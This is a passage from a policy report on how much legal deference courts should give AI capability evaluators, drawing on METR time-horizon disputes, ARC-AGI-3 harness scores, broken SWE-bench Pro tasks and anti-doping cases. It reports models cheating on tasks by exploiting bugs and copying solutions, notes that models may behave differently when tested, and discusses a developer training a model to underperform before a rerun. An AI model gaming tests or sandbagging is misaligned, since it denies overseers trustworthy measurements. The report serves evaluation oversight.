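Only the first row concerns an acknowledged mistake. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program included an extra term that made the curves too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Whether using that program would count as a departure depends on the standard's wording. If the standard specified the curve METR meant to fit, an evaluator who used the faulty program departed from the standard. If it required METR's program, the same evaluator complied, and the mistake was in the method.

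The other rows involve choices that competent statisticians could disagree about. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop might suggest that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic denied training on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

None of these changes alone would bring 71 hours below 24, but the result changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counts the cheating runs. Reprocessing the data moved Landis's value by less than 0.8, far too little to clear him. METR's result therefore seems less secure than his, even though 71 is about three times the threshold and his 6.14 was only 1.6 times the laboratory's 3.8.

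The intervals around the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates also both include 24 hours. If the uncertainty is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 10% chance that the true horizon is below 24 hours under the 71-hour estimate, and roughly a 12% chance that it is above 24 hours under the 11.3-hour estimate. Each calculation assumes that its way of counting cheating is correct, and the two sides disagree about which way is correct.

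A law with such a threshold should let an evaluator report that its data support neither answer. Anti-doping laboratories can already report something similar, called an atypical finding, as one did for Peter Bol's B sample.

### Who holds the evidence

The developer would need the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run, to check whether reviewers had missed other cheating or misjudged the runs they flagged. The evaluator has the transcripts but has good reason to be careful about sharing them. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks, and a developer that saw the rest could train its next model on them. WADA refused to give Veerpalu's experts the test kits because it had a similar fear.

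Although a model usually runs on its developer's servers, the developer may not have its own records of a test. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests, requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the data. METR requires the same of companies that host open models for its private tasks. These agreements protect the tests, but they can leave a developer as dependent on the evaluator's records as an athlete is on the laboratory's.

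A court could deal with most of this by letting the developer's expert read the transcripts under a confidentiality order. It should not restrict access to the judge or a neutral expert. CAS rejected an offer of similarly limited access in the hammer throwers' case.

The evaluator should also keep the runs it abandons. METR often has to restart runs because its systems break down or a task needs fixing. The Paris analysts' reasons were ordinary too, but nobody could check them once the analysts had overwritten their runs.

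Sometimes the developer controls the evidence. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the published report omitted most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic had removed it to keep confidential details from other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. An outside critic who thought the estimate too low would have to dispute it without seeing all the evidence available to Anthropic.

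### A rerun as a B sample

Unlike urine, a model's weights do not degrade, and every copy is identical. Another evaluator can repeat the test if the developer keeps the exact version that the first evaluator tested. METR says one of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, which is short compared with most lawsuits.

But the developer would be holding its own B sample, and could train the model to score lower before the second test. Someone independent would therefore need to record a digital fingerprint of the weights at the time of the first test, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. If the evaluator could reach the model only through the developer's servers, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's, someone would also have to confirm that the servers were running the right version.

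A rerun would be good at exposing a broken test environment or a wrong setting. It would not settle how to count cheating, because the second evaluator would face the same choice. The repeat runs of Landis's T/E test had a similar limitation, since they all relied on the same single ion. A rerun would also do little to narrow the confidence interval, because it would use the same tasks, and METR's March analysis identifies task selection as the main source of uncertainty.

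It would be more useful to fix the bugs that the model exploited and test it again. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the second evaluator should also state what the task forbids. If the model then solved the long tasks without cheating, the regulator would have the evidence it lacked. If the model failed them, the developer's figure of 11.3 hours would look much more plausible.

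The second evaluator could also use longer tasks. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. These should give better evidence about a 24-hour threshold. But the law would have to specify whether a regulator may use a test that did not exist at the time of the first finding, as WADA's timing rules do for new decision limits.

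### Two harnesses, two correct scores

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

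The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW also admitted that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

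If a law set a threshold of 80% (another invented figure), the developer and the regulator could each cite a different valid score, and neither would have to show that ARC Prize had made a mistake. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with its own developer's features. A law about dangerous abilities should usually use the second kind of test, because people who misuse a model will use the best tools they can get.

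OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July 2026 because it thought the scores were too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI recommended that people comparing models use tests with its preferred settings, but it did not accuse ARC Prize of breaking a rule. If a high score triggered legal duties, OpenAI would have reason to defend the official harness, so a regulator should choose the harness before anybody knows the scores.

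ARC Prize also has a written testing policy, which it invites outsiders to hold it to. The policy limits spending to $10,000 for any single run on the semi-private games, which it uses to test leading models. Yet the 12 Astra results it published cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize may have added the limit after those runs, or it may define a run more narrowly. If these runs did break the policy, they would expose a weakness in the causal test. A run that stopped at $10,000 might have scored lower, so the developer could shift the burden of proof by arguing that the overspending could have caused a high score. But the extra money would only have made the result more accurate, by revealing more of what the model can do.

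### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

An evaluator can also follow every instruction and still get a misleading result because the benchmark contains faulty tasks. SWE-bench Pro asks models to make changes to real software and uses hidden tests to check the results. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it to replace that older benchmark. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

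An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's software agents then examined these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor of a benchmark that ranks its own models, but the outside reviewers found even more broken tasks, which supports its conclusion.

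The faults can raise or lower a score. Some hidden tests reject working programs for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned. Others check so little that an incomplete program can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

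The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so at least 75 of those passes were on broken tasks. The pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72% to 100%. A finding that such a model exceeded 70% would still hold after the audit, but whether it exceeded 85% would be uncertain. A developer with the task-by-task results could calculate the correct figure, but under Article 3.2.2 it would have no departure from the rules to prove, because the evaluator had run the benchmark as its designers intended.

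### Four degrees of deference

Nobody appears to have published a scheme for how far courts or regulators should defer to AI evaluators. METR came closest in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It added that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. The four degrees in this table, and the conditions for each, are this report's own analysis, based on the doping cases.

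| Deference | Written standard | Known error | Preserved evidence | Access for the challenger | Findings below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | Not needed | The raw records, from which the regulator must prove its case | The same records | Same treatment |
| Evidential weight only | A clear description of the method is enough | A stated range of uncertainty | Transcripts, or the report counts for less | Enough to test the main conclusions | Same rule, but often less weight |
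| Presumption of procedural compliance | Detailed, and fixed before the test | How often evaluators make mistakes in following it | All transcripts, including abandoned runs, and the tested model | Full access, at least for an expert | Same presumption about the steps, but none that the ability is absent |
| Presumption covering the method too | Detailed, with independent review of the method | How often the test is wrong near the threshold | The same, plus the data used to validate the method | The same, plus the validation data | Only if somebody has measured how often the test misses an ability |

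If the court gives the evaluator no deference, a report proves nothing by itself, and the regulator has to call the people who ran the test and take the court through the transcripts. This is appropriate if the evaluator keeps its methods secret or the developer can rewrite the evaluator's conclusions, but it would be wasteful for a competent evaluator with good records.

A court that gives a report evidential weight decides how convincing it is, as a California court would with an audit under SB 813. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would be fairly convincing, because it sets out all three figures and explains why METR distrusts them. The court could reasonably accept METR's view that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it should give that view less weight than if the supporting benchmark scores had come from someone other than OpenAI.

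A presumption of procedural compliance would require a much more detailed standard than any of these evaluators has published. The standard would have to specify the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the spending limit and the treatment of cheating, and the developer should not write it. A regulator would also need to know how often evaluators fail to follow the standard, which it could learn by giving several evaluators the same model and comparing their records and results.

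If the presumption also covered the method, the developer in the 24-hour dispute would have to prove that the law's way of counting cheating was unsound. That is a heavy burden to impose without knowing how often the test is wrong. In a January note, METR (2026) put its usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. With a factor-of-two error, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours could measure anywhere from 10 to 40. The threshold would also have to lie within the range where the test is reliable, and METR considered its suite unreliable above 16 hours.

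Even a precise measurement may not show whether a model has the ability that a law concerns. The same METR note reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. A presumption about the method should therefore cover only the ability that the evaluator has tested.

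Outsiders would also have to examine the method, which is difficult when the tasks must stay secret. ARC Prize has an academic panel that reviews its policy and general approach but not each result. Review by a panel that could also read the private tasks and check the error estimates would be a better basis for a presumption than the consultation that Article 3.2.1 accepts but does not define.

### When the result is below the threshold

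Some findings that a model is below a threshold deserve considerable weight. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the invented 24-hour threshold, so most of the errors in METR's March analysis would not change the finding that the model is below it.

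But a low score may be due to the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores show. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. It is reasonable to presume that an evaluator who reports a low score followed the procedure, but a court should therefore not infer from this presumption that the model lacks the ability.

A low result is also less likely to face a challenge, because the developer is happy with it and the people the model might harm have neither the transcripts nor the model. A law that presumed such results correct would need to give the regulator the right to have another evaluator test the preserved model, with a harness the developer did not choose.
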